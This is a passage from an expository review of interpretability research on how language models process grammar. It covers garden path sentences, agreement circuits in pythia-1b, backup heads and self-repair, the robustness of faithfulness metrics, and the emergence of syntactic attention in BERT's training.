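Hanna and Mueller also conclude from those averages that Pythia represents both readings. In both types of sentence, more than half of the features for each reading were active, even though a sparse autoencoder's features are inactive on most text. Hanna and Mueller did not run the same test on unambiguous sentences, which would have shown how active the features are when only one reading is possible.

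Hanna and Mueller also trained probes to estimate whether the noun depends on the verb, as it does in the first reading. The probes assigned both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. This evidence is weaker because the probes often assigned some probability to the impossible reading of an unambiguous sentence too. Hanna and Mueller note that even if both readings are present, the model may have no mechanism that identifies them as alternatives.

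Holding several readings might explain why garden path sentences surprise models so much less than people. In "brought" sentences, people take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the words that reveal the structure than in an unambiguous version. The delay predicted from GPT-2's probabilities is about 8 milliseconds. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this explanation with models that build sentence trees explicitly, which let them limit how many trees a model considered at once. Limits of two to ten trees generally increased the predicted delay, but not nearly enough to match the delay in people. Even when they removed every tree with the correct structure, the predicted delay was still far too small. A model's mild surprise at "was" is therefore not good evidence that it was already holding the second reading.

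### Asking what the sentence meant

People often keep their first reading of such a sentence after finishing it. Many who read "The boy fed the chicken smiled" answer "yes" to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", although the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to the boy. Hanna and Mueller asked both models such questions. Pythia often gave the same answer regardless of the question. Gemma was right 83.3% of the time on "knew" sentences and 70.9% on "signed" sentences, compared with 50% for guessing.

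If Gemma worked out its answers from the structure it had already computed, the features important for predicting the next word should also be important for answering. But the two circuits shared only 0% of their combined features for "knew" sentences and 0.2% for "signed" sentences. Gemma also didn't appear to compute new grammatical features. The most important features for its answers just promoted "Yes" or "No", and some of them were active on phrases like "Of course".

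Removing features gave a similar but less clear result. Hanna and Mueller removed the ten strongest next-word features for each reading. Accuracy changed by at most two percentage points on questions about the same type of sentence used to find the features. Removing features found with "brought" sentences had a larger effect on questions about "signed" sentences. Accuracy rose to 79.2% without the features for the first reading and fell to 60.4% without those for the second. These changes would be expected if Gemma used grammatical features to answer, but each amounts to only four or five questions out of 48.

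There are other reasons to think the answers may involve grammar. Gemma's next-word circuits were very incomplete, so they could be missing features that both tasks use. Also, the ranking for questions was based on the preference for "Yes" over "No", not for the correct answer over the wrong one. A feature that helped Gemma answer both kinds of question correctly would raise this preference when the correct answer was "Yes" and lower it when the correct answer was "No", so it could look unimportant on average.

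The sparse autoencoders may also have missed information that depends on earlier words. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Mueller, argue in *Priors in Time* that standard sparse autoencoders treat the features at each word as independent of those at earlier words. They trained an alternative that separates what the context predicts from what each new word adds. They tested both methods in Gemma-2-2B on garden path sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. Grouping words by their standard features suggested the misleading structure, while grouping them by the context component of the new method gave the correct one. This test measured similarity between activations, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses that structure to answer questions.

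Larger models also have trouble with these questions. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models. When GPT-5 reasoned only a little before answering, it got 46.8% right on garden path sentences and 93.7% on other difficult ones. More reasoning added between 29 and 55 percentage points, depending on the type of garden path sentence. People, who saw the words one at a time, got 25.8% right.

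A wrong answer does not always mean that the model misread the grammar, because answers depend on plausibility as well as structure. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the test counts "no" as the right answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?", but the man may well have been hunting that deer. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, a study of the same kind of sentence, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) replaced "the deer" with "the child", a less likely thing to hunt. People and many models then made fewer errors, and in people this change mattered more than the order of the clauses.

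### The discarded reading affects later text

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether a garden path sentence affects what a model writes next. After the sentence about the deer, the model reads "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured the log-odds that "the baby" is the object of "washed" rather than the start of a new clause. A missing comma or a particular verb could affect this by itself, so the measure combines four versions of the first sentence:

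```
effect = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma)
         − (hunted, with comma − slept, with comma)
```

The reader can first take "the deer" as an object only when the verb is "hunted" and no comma follows it. Across 22 models, the average effect was 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds that the model treats "the baby" as an object. This effect was 76% as large as that of a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

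The reason is that a next-word predictor never changes its activations at earlier words. It computes the activations at "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and later words can still attend to them. Ding replaced these activations with ones from the version of the sentence with a comma, where the deer is clearly the subject. On average, only 37% of the effect remained, and almost none remained in the two largest models, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" left the effect intact.

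This partly revises Hanna and Mueller's account. Models do reuse the structure they computed earlier, at least when they continue the text. Question answering still looks like a separate process, because sentences with a larger effect on later text did not produce more wrong answers in the ten models where Ding could compare the two.

Ding also found stronger evidence of a shallow cue. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the words "hunted the deer", but grammar rules out the deer as the object. This sentence had only 12% of the garden path sentence's effect in the median model, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. In these models, both a grammatical analysis and the mere sequence of neighbouring words affect later text.

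The discarded reading is also hard to reduce to one feature. Ding trained a probe to tell subjects from objects at "the deer", and it was at least 96% accurate in all seven models. But shifting the activations along the probe's direction weakened the effect more than shifting them along random directions in only three of the models.

Facts persist in a similar way after they are corrected. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", the word "Thursday" still influenced later predictions in eight of nine models. In six of the nine, though, information about the old day reached the answer through the words in between, whereas later text draws directly on "the deer".

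## Backup mechanisms and the many small contributors to grammatical behaviour

In temporarily ambiguous sentences, a grammatical feature and a shallow cue often push a model towards the same word. If either is enough on its own, a researcher who removes one sees almost no change and may conclude that the removed one does nothing. A behaviour can also depend on thousands of parts that each contribute a little, in which case no short list of parts can explain it. Both problems limit how complete a readable circuit can be.

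### A second route for the subject's number

The agreement circuit in pythia-1b runs through head 7 in layer 13, but other heads carry the subject's number too. These are the top five in Yao and colleagues' ranking, scored by the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency:

| Head | Score |
|---|---|
| Layer 13, head 7 | 67.1% |
| Layer 15, head 2 | 14.2% |
| Layer 7, head 6 | 6.4% |
| Layer 15, head 7 | 3.9% |
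| Layer 13, head 4 | 2.7% |

Head 2 in layer 15 gets the subject's number mostly from the subject. The main head also gets some of this information from the preposition, such as "near" in "the guard near the doctors", where other neurons carry the subject's number. Swapping only what the main head takes from the preposition had about half the effect of swapping only what it takes from the subject. The 18-neuron circuit leaves out both head 2 and the neurons at the preposition.

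The second head does not fully substitute for the main one, since removing the main head removes two-thirds of the model's preference for the correct verb. However, the second head scored 14.2% while the main head was working. It might do more once the main head is gone, and scoring heads one at a time cannot show whether it does.

### Two channels, either of which is enough

Suppose a model has two channels, A and B, that carry the subject's number to the verb, and that it prefers "are" over "is" by 4. The table compares the case where either channel alone can produce the full preference with the case where A contributes 3 and B contributes 1.

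| Channels removed | Preference if either is enough | Preference if contributions add up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

When the contributions of two channels, A and B, add up, removing A might lower performance by 3, removing B by 1, and removing both by 4, so single ablations measure each contribution correctly. When either channel is enough on its own, removing just one has no effect, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A circuit consisting of A alone would then have a perfect faithfulness of 1. Its completeness would also be 1, which is as bad as having no circuit at all, because B still produces the full behaviour after A is removed.

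The reverse experiment starts with both channels off and restores one at a time. If either channel is enough on its own, each restores the full 4, so together they seem to contribute 8. That total overstates their combined effect, but the experiment does reveal both channels.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to sort the connections in a circuit into types named after logic gates. Two inputs form an OR gate if either is enough, an AND gate if both are necessary, and an ADDER gate if their effects add up. Removing parts can miss inputs to an OR gate, because the other input is still enough. Restoring parts can miss inputs to an AND gate, because restoring one of two necessary parts does nothing. A connection that only restoring finds therefore probably belongs to an OR gate.

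They tried this on GPT-2 with three tasks, including the choice between "themselves" and "herself" after "Many girls insulted". Removing a circuit found with both experiments did more damage than removing one of similar size found by ablation alone. Circuits found by ablation alone also varied more from run to run, as one would expect if the method keeps only one input to each OR gate, chosen partly by chance.

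Trying every combination of parts would avoid the problem but is impractical. The 128 heads of pythia-1b form 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three, and its neurons form more than eight billion pairs.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers first encountered this problem in a language model by accident. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found three heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end of the sentence, and called them name movers. When they removed all three to check that they had not missed any, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

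Other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mostly copied "John".

This led them to propose a stricter test of completeness. If a researcher removes any set of parts from both the circuit and the whole model, the two should still perform about equally well. Their circuit of 26 heads passed when they chose the sets at random or removed all heads of one kind. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gap between circuit and model, the gap reached 87% of the model's original preference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as theirs, so testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed that those heads were missing.

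Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a seven-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the right answer. Some late neuron layers, which normally make the model's top-ranked word less probable, did so less strongly. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes made up for about 70% of the resulting loss in that word's score. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against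 concluding that a part is unimportant because removing it has little effect.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text in several models, including pythia-1b. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the correct next word with how much that score drops when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3, which they call self-repair. Self-repair was common in the later layers of every model, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

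Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup mechanisms. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division leaves the other components' contributions slightly larger, including those that support the correct word. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling alone makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the words where the head matters most, though they consider the number a rough guide.

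They are not very worried about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few heads matter so much more than the rest that a researcher will still notice them even if ablation understates their effects. Borderline components are the most likely to be wrongly included or left out, and a secondary channel such as head 2 in layer 15 could easily be one of them.

### Dormant or already active

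Two studies from 2026 disagree about what a backup does while the model is intact. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat it as dormant. They found that removing the three main name movers in GPT-2 lowered the preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. They also proved that no method that scores parts one at a time in the intact model can always tell a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

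Their solution is to measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking no longer picked out the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The method needs only a few runs per head instead of a search through all combinations, but the researcher must already know the main heads.

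Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of removing this signal all at once, Ahmad and colleagues turned it down in steps, from its normal value (1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1). A backup that switches on when needed should do nothing new until the signal has become weak enough. What they found was close to a straight line:

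```
contribution = baseline + slope × signal
```

A neuron with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes 1 − 3 = −2 with the normal signal, which works against the correct answer. With the signal at neutral, it contributes 1. The neuron follows the same rule in both cases, but an experimenter who only compares the two sees a gain of 3 and may think that a backup has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such parts counterweights. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. They chose parts that directly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

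The two results are compatible to some extent. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup is possible, not that real models have one. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many apparent backups leave a trace in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues could use the model's parameters alone to partly predict how strongly a part would respond, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Either way, removing one part and looking at the output understates what that part was doing.

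The agreement circuit may also contain counterweights. Five of its neurons oppose the correct verb, and they respond to the grammatical number supplied by the main head. Removing the head should therefore silence them too, which would hide some of the head's support for the correct verb. Ablating these neurons one at a time strengthens the preference for the correct verb by 2.7% to 7.0%, and ablating all five strengthens it by about a quarter, which is consistent with their effects simply adding up. The neurons do not compensate for one another, but each is easy to overlook because its effect is small.

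### What a long tail does to an explanation

The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that the importance of attention heads follows a power law, with a few critical heads and many that a model can do without. In a simple power law, the *n*th most important contributor has 1/*n* the effect of the most important one, so the second has half the effect and the hundredth has a hundredth.

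Suppose that 10,000 parts contribute to a behaviour in this way and that their effects add up. The share of the behaviour that the top *k* parts account for is

```
(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000)
```

The bottom line comes to about 9.79, which gives these results:

| Share of the behaviour | Parts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 75 |
| 90% | about 3,760 |
| 99% | about 9,070 |

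A patient researcher could study 75 parts by hand and explain half of the behaviour. Reaching 90% takes 50 times as many parts, and by then each new one adds less than 0.003%. The parts after the 75th are each too small to be worth describing individually, but together they account for the other half of the behaviour.

Agreement in pythia-1b is far more concentrated. One head and 18 neurons have a necessity of 78%, whereas the top 19 parts in the invented case account for 36%, and reaching 78% would take about 1,160 parts. The comparison is rough because necessity is measured by removing parts together, not by adding up their separate effects. GPT-2's ability to continue a repeated passage is also concentrated. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating five heads removes 60.8% of the benefit the model gets from the repetition.

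Most of the concentration in pythia-1b comes from its main head, though. Yao and colleagues also ranked the model's neurons and measured how much the top 1,024 added to the effect of attention heads alone. The first 16 provided 52% of the gain in necessity and 65% of the gain in sufficiency. If the effects of the 1,024 neurons fell off as 1/*n*, the first 16 would provide 45%. The neurons' effects are therefore only somewhat more concentrated than that, and the other 1,008 neurons provide a third to a half of the gain.

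### Whether the tail is noise

One response to the many small contributors is to ignore them. Training adjusts every parameter a little at a time, so we should expect thousands of parts to end up with tiny, accidental effects on the choice between "is" and "are". A useful explanation leaves these effects out. Some evidence supports this view. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head, roughly 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely changed their effect on the output, and the changes in the other 40% were small and largely cancelled out. In pythia-1b, replacing the activations of all the neurons outside the circuit, in the same places as the circuit's own neurons, hardly affected agreement.

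That last test left the circuit working, so it could have missed a backup, just as removing B has no visible effect while A is intact. But any backup must be weak, because the model keeps only 22% of its preference for the correct verb when the circuit is removed.

A stronger objection is that these measurements are averages. A part can have a small average effect because it does a little in every sentence or a lot in a few. A neuron that is solely responsible for the right verb in one sentence out of 1,000, and does nothing in the rest, would have an average effect of 0.1% of the total, which would place it around 100th among the 10,000 parts above. If it mattered in one sentence out of 10,000, it would rank around 1,000th, far down in the part of the list that nobody examines. Rushing and Nanda found that heads tend to have large direct effects on only a small share of words, so they measured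 self-repair on the 2% of words where each head contributed most.

Averages can also hide a part's effect completely. A neuron that always favours the verb matching the nearest noun would help after "the keys to the cabinets" and hurt by the same amount after "the keys to the cabinet". Yao and colleagues balanced their test sentences so that the second noun matches the subject in number half the time. On such a set, this neuron's average effect would be zero, though it could still cause mistakes.

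The mistakes of pythia-1b suggest that something like this happens. The model gets both sentences right in 94.8% of test pairs, and its errors occur where the two nouns differ in number, whereas random noise would also cause errors where the nouns match. Yao and colleagues suggest that the nearer noun sometimes influences the model, but they did not trace the errors to particular neurons.

The circuit's weak results after an adverb are another example. A ranking based on sentences without adverbs would give researchers no reason to examine the parts that must contribute heavily when an adverb is present.

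Some of the tail is probably noise, but a small average effect is not enough to show which parts are. Separating noise from real contributions requires finding the sentences where a part matters most, or the combinations of parts whose removal does the most unexpected damage. Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to find such combinations. Most of the sets they found mixed different kinds of heads, and the team could not say what they had in common.

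## How much of grammatical behaviour has been explained

This table grades the main studies of finished models on the four levels of explanation, from locating the parts involved to accounting for all of the behaviour, mistakes included:

| Case | Locating the parts | Predicting interventions | Stating the procedure | Accounting for all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence trees in BERT | No; BERT may not use the tree | No | No | No |
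| Number units in a recurrent network | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Feature circuits for agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B | Mostly, apart from the error terms | Partly | In outline | No; the readable circuits cover about a fifth |
| Agreement circuit in pythia-1b | Mostly | Yes, except after an adverb | Only once the model has found the subject | No |
| Shared filler-gap mechanism | Yes, a few heads | Mostly, but less well across clauses | In outline | No; what blocks a gap is mostly unknown |
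| Temporarily ambiguous sentences | Partly | Yes in Pythia-70M, less cleanly in Gemma-2-2B | No | No |

Researchers have done better at predicting the effects of interventions than at describing the procedure a model follows. They can often reverse a model's grammatical choice without being able to say how the model normally makes it. Nobody has reached the fourth level for any construction.

### Auditing the agreement circuit

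The circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in pythia-1b is the strongest of these cases. How strong it looks depends on what one compares it with. Yao and colleagues say that it captures nearly all of the agreement information within a chosen scope, meaning the head and every neuron in the same places as the circuit's own. Averaging out that whole scope lowers the model's preference for the correct verb from 3.48 to 0.58, compared with 0.76 for the circuit alone, so the circuit has most of the scope's effect:

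```
(3.48 − 0.76) / (3.48 − 0.58) = 94%
```

The circuit's necessity is only 78% because it is measured against the model's whole preference. This comparison is the better measure of how much of the behaviour depends on the circuit. The analysis leaves out the weaker second head and the neurons at the preposition ("near" in "the guard near the doctors"), which are not negligible. The strongest neuron at the preposition has an estimated effect of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the strongest at the subject and 0.69 for the strongest at the last word. Ignoring the neurons at the two occurrences of "the" is safer, since none has an estimated effect above 0.04.

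Yao and colleagues also left the neurons of the first layer, layer 0, at the subject out of scope, because averaging them out does so much damage. It raises the model's error on the correct verb by 0.82 nats, making the verb less than half as probable, while doing the same in layer 5 changes almost nothing. They suggest that layer 0 may build the number feature and that their circuit only transports it. If so, the circuit lacks the beginning of the mechanism as well as the step that finds the subject. But this test measured the probability of the correct verb, not the model's preference for it over the wrong one. Averaging out layer 0 might make the noun hard to recognise, which would lower that probability even if the layer has no special role in grammatical number.

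The hand-picked neurons are less of a problem than they sound, because an automatic method would also have found them. Before using RelP, Yao and colleagues had looked for a direction in each layer that represents grammatical number, and they added a few neurons whose output pointed along it. All 18 neurons in the final circuit are also among the top 35 in two versions of the RelP ranking and in a third ranking based on integrated gradients. However, the top 35 include 17 other neurons, and choosing which to keep took human judgement.

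The circuit's failure after an adverb is more serious, because it concerns ordinary sentences that the model handles well. A similar weakness is that the circuit's signal is evidently not quite the same in every sentence. Yao and colleagues took the circuit's activations from one type of sentence and inserted them into another type whose subject had the opposite number. Activations from "The guard that liked the doctor" had a sufficiency of 97% in sentences like "The guards near the doctor". Activations from the simple opening "The guard" reached only 59% there, although transfer in the opposite direction reached 85%.

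### What 337 studies cover

Agreement is also a favourable case to judge by, because it has been studied more than many other grammatical phenomena. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles that tested grammar in transformers and appeared by the end of July 2025. Agreement, word order, parts of speech and sentence trees each have more than 50 studies, while filler-gap dependencies, negation and the reference of words like "themselves" have far fewer. Most articles (62%) examine only one type of phenomenon, and 91% include English. 59% study only models like BERT, and 28% study only next-word predictors.

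Graichen and colleagues had hoped to work out from all these results what models know about syntax. They gave up because the studies defined their phenomena and ran their tests too differently, and many articles did not give the model's full name. Instead, they compared scores on BLiMP, the collection of English minimal pairs, from the 25 studies that reported them in a usable form. The average score was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

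Only 11 studies broke their scores down by phenomenon. The median model got more than 85% right on each of the three kinds of agreement. It got less than 75% on islands, quantifiers, words like "ever", the reference of pronouns and two other categories that involve meaning as well as form. Islands and quantifiers were the hardest. These medians include models trained on very little text. Scores rise with the amount of training data, so the medians are a poor guide to the best current models. The best model in the comparison, a large version of RoBERTa, matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories.

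Agreement, the part of grammar that researchers have explained best, is also easy for models and easy to test. Nobody has traced a model's handling of islands or quantifiers to a handful of neurons. The 78% figure for agreement is therefore not a reliable estimate for grammar in general.

### Scores that depend on the test

Even for one well-studied circuit, the score can change a great deal with details of the experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John". The original study reported a faithfulness of 87%. It replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over similar sentences, and it specified at which words each head belonged to the circuit. Miller and colleagues varied these choices:

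| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate single connections instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Insert activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at every word, not only at the specified ones | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the averages | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

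The score above 100% worries them because ablating connections at specific words matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit more closely than the original test did.

The last row of the table is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the full model prefers the right name by 4 in one sentence and by 1 in another, and the circuit alone prefers it by 3 and by 2. The average preference is 2.5 in both cases, so the circuit scores 100% even though it matches the model on neither sentence. Scoring each sentence separately gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the real circuit, which reproduces GPT-2's preference fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences. A few sentences have scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

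Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a written program rather than trained, so its mechanism is known. At each character, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero removes that information and breaks the model, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so by that test it does not belong. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues graded them by the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

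The same applies to agreement. Yao and colleagues' replacement activations all come from sentence openings that a verb could follow, so they preserve whatever makes the model predict a verb. The circuit therefore explains how pythia-1b chooses between "is" and "are", but not why it predicts a verb at all. The choice is worth explaining, but the 78% score means little without this qualification.

### Several explanations for one network

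A different worry is that two incompatible explanations could both get perfect scores. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks so small that they could list every candidate circuit. In one example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as:

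```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

The two formulas always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate steps. Only the first checks whether A and B are both true. To find out which steps a network uses, a researcher can change the activations that supposedly represent one of the steps and see whether the output changes as the formula predicts.

Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms in this way on the same network. Both passed perfectly, and each fitted in several places in it. When they started from circuits instead, they found many that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They suggest that researchers could either stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict or control the network, or adopt stricter criteria.

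It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation, whereas researchers can test explanations of grammar on any number of new sentences. But a language model also has far more parts that could form rival circuits. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons in pythia-1b with and without the effects that pass through later neuron layers. The two rankings share 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. This suggests that researchers can be fairly confident about the strongest contributors to agreement, but that the choice of method heavily affects which weaker ones they identify.

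### Matching any algorithm to any network

Testing whether a network follows an algorithm requires an alignment, a rule that says which activations stand for which value of each variable in the algorithm. In distributed alignment search, the rule uses one or a few directions in activation space. More complicated rules are possible, but Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that unrestricted nonlinear alignments can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. Futrell and Mahowald cite this work when they warn about methods with too much freedom.

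In an extreme case, an alignment can get a perfect score on a network that has no representation of a subject. Suppose a network has memorised the right verb for each of 1,000 sentence openings, and each opening produces its own pattern of activations. A researcher who believes that the network computes a variable called "number of the subject" can sort the 1,000 patterns into two lists, singular and plural, and use the lists as the alignment. To change the variable from singular to plural, the researcher replaces the current pattern with one from the plural list. The network then predicts "are", as the algorithm would, but only the researcher's lists contain the information about which openings have plural subjects.

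Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond to the general worry that such matches are too easy to find. Millière (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, summarises their response in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article. They would allow only reasonably simple alignments, such as linear ones that then group similar values together, and would require the algorithm to predict what the model does under new interventions and on unfamiliar inputs. Millière considers the second requirement more important. It rules out the memorising network, because the lists have no entry for the 1,001st opening.

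A researcher who allows only simple alignments, such as straight directions, will miss anything the model represents in a more complicated way. Requiring alignments to generalise avoids this problem, and research on grammar shows that this requirement can be hard to meet. Kumon and Yanaka's directions for filler-gap dependencies failed on new words in a new template, even though a linear direction is about as simple as an alignment can be. The number direction in pythia-1b has done better so far, because its circuit also works on Wikipedia sentences and new nouns. The failure with the adverb is the kind this requirement should expose. The reply therefore answers the claim that any algorithm will do, but it leaves open how much generalisation is enough.

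### Whether models follow algorithms

Millière thinks that Futrell and Mahowald ask too little of interpretability when they describe grammar in models as a real pattern, meaning a high-level description that is useful for prediction. Millière thinks that language models implement specific algorithms for linguistic tasks, and that researchers can find out which ones. A description of how a circuit's parts interact is only a sketch of a mechanism. An algorithm is more abstract, because different circuits, or a circuit and a brain, could carry out the same sequence of steps in different ways.

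To study agreement, a researcher would write down an algorithm with variables such as the subject's number, the nearer noun's number and the verb's form. They would then look for a simple alignment between these variables and the model's internal states, and test whether swapping each variable has the predicted effect across many sentences and places in the model. Millière argues that if models had learned an algorithm that linguists had proposed, this would support it as a robust solution to a hard problem, but if they had learned a different one, linguists might have to reconsider what people do.

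Futrell and Mahowald doubt that the answers will be clear-cut, because interpretability results are hard to interpret, and they think linguists may have to accept "shades of gray".

The agreement circuit partly supports both sides. Researchers can swap its variable for grammatical number, and the verb usually changes to match, as Millière would expect. But the swap takes the model only 83% of the way to the other verb, and five of the circuit's neurons work against the correct answer. A textbook algorithm would have no such components. Millière could call them implementation details, but that answer would not work for the adverb, where the swap fails to reverse the model's choice at all.

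The dispute would be easier to judge if researchers compared rival algorithms for finding the subject, since that is where a grammatical rule and a shallow cue differ. Most of the sentences in Yao and colleagues' tests cannot distinguish "agree with the subject" from "agree with the first noun", because the subject comes first. One set can, because it uses sentences such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors", where the first noun is "office". Changing "guard" to "guards" leaves the first noun the same, so a model that agreed with the first noun would not change its preferred verb. Pythia-1b's preference switches from 4.33 in favour of the original verb to 4.31 against it, so the model does not use this rule. It could still be using a slightly better shortcut, such as agreeing with the first noun that is not part of a prepositional phrase.

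## The sudden appearance of syntactic attention in BERT's training

Trained BERT models have attention heads that follow particular grammatical relations, but studying finished models can't show whether BERT needed those heads to learn grammar. To investigate, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT-base from scratch many times and tracked its syntactic attention structure across checkpoints. In some runs, they changed the training to make that structure harder or easier to form.

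The training procedure hides about 15% of the words in each text, and BERT's loss on them is the average of −log p(correct word). A loss of 1.77 means BERT typically gives the correct word a probability of e^−1.77, or about 17%.

### Scoring attention against parsed sentences

To measure the structure, Chen and colleagues compared BERT's attention with 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents that have a dependency tree for every sentence. Suppose a head has these weights for "cats" in "dogs chase cats":

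| Other word | Its attention to "cats" | Attention from "cats" to it | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| chase | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The largest weight is 0.7, so the head correctly predicts that "cats" depends on "chase". The researchers repeat this for every head and every word, then pick the best head for each grammatical relation. If the best head for articles is right on 90 of 100 words, the best for subjects on 30 of 50 and the best for objects on 40 of 50, the overall score, called the unlabeled attachment score, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The scorer uses the known relation to decide which head to consult, so the score does not mean that anyone could parse a new sentence from BERT's attention alone.

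They dated sudden changes by looking for the checkpoint *t* where a curve *f* bends upwards most sharply:

```
bend(t) = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]
```

If the score is 20% at step 15,000, 22% at step 20,000 and 42% at step 25,000, the bend at step 20,000 is 20 − 2 = 18 points. Even a smooth curve has a sharpest bend somewhere, so the formula can be used to find when a jump happened only if other evidence shows that there was one.

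### Structure first, then grammar

In each of three runs with different random starting parameters, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. Each step used 256 texts of 512 tokens, so BERT had processed about 2.6 billion tokens before the drop began. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of the drop and then levelled off. Later in the drop, BERT's accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs also began to rise sharply. By step 100,000 the loss was 1.77 and accuracy was 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

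Chen and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions in which BERT's representations of texts vary. This number fell during most of training but rose between the two jumps. They interpret this period as one when the model rapidly absorbs information.

The order suggests that the structure makes the grammar possible, but a third change could have caused both. Across 25 published BERTs that differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data, the attachment score did not correlate with loss or BLiMP accuracy. This seems to count against a direct link, but it would also happen if BERT needed a certain amount of structure and gained nothing from more. To find out whether the link was causal, the researchers had to change the structure themselves.

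### Penalising the structure

They added a term to the training objective for every pair of words *i* and *j* with a grammatical link between them:

```
γ(i, j)   = strongest attention from i to j in any head
            + strongest attention from j to i in any head

objective = loss + λ × Σ over linked pairs γ(i, j)
```

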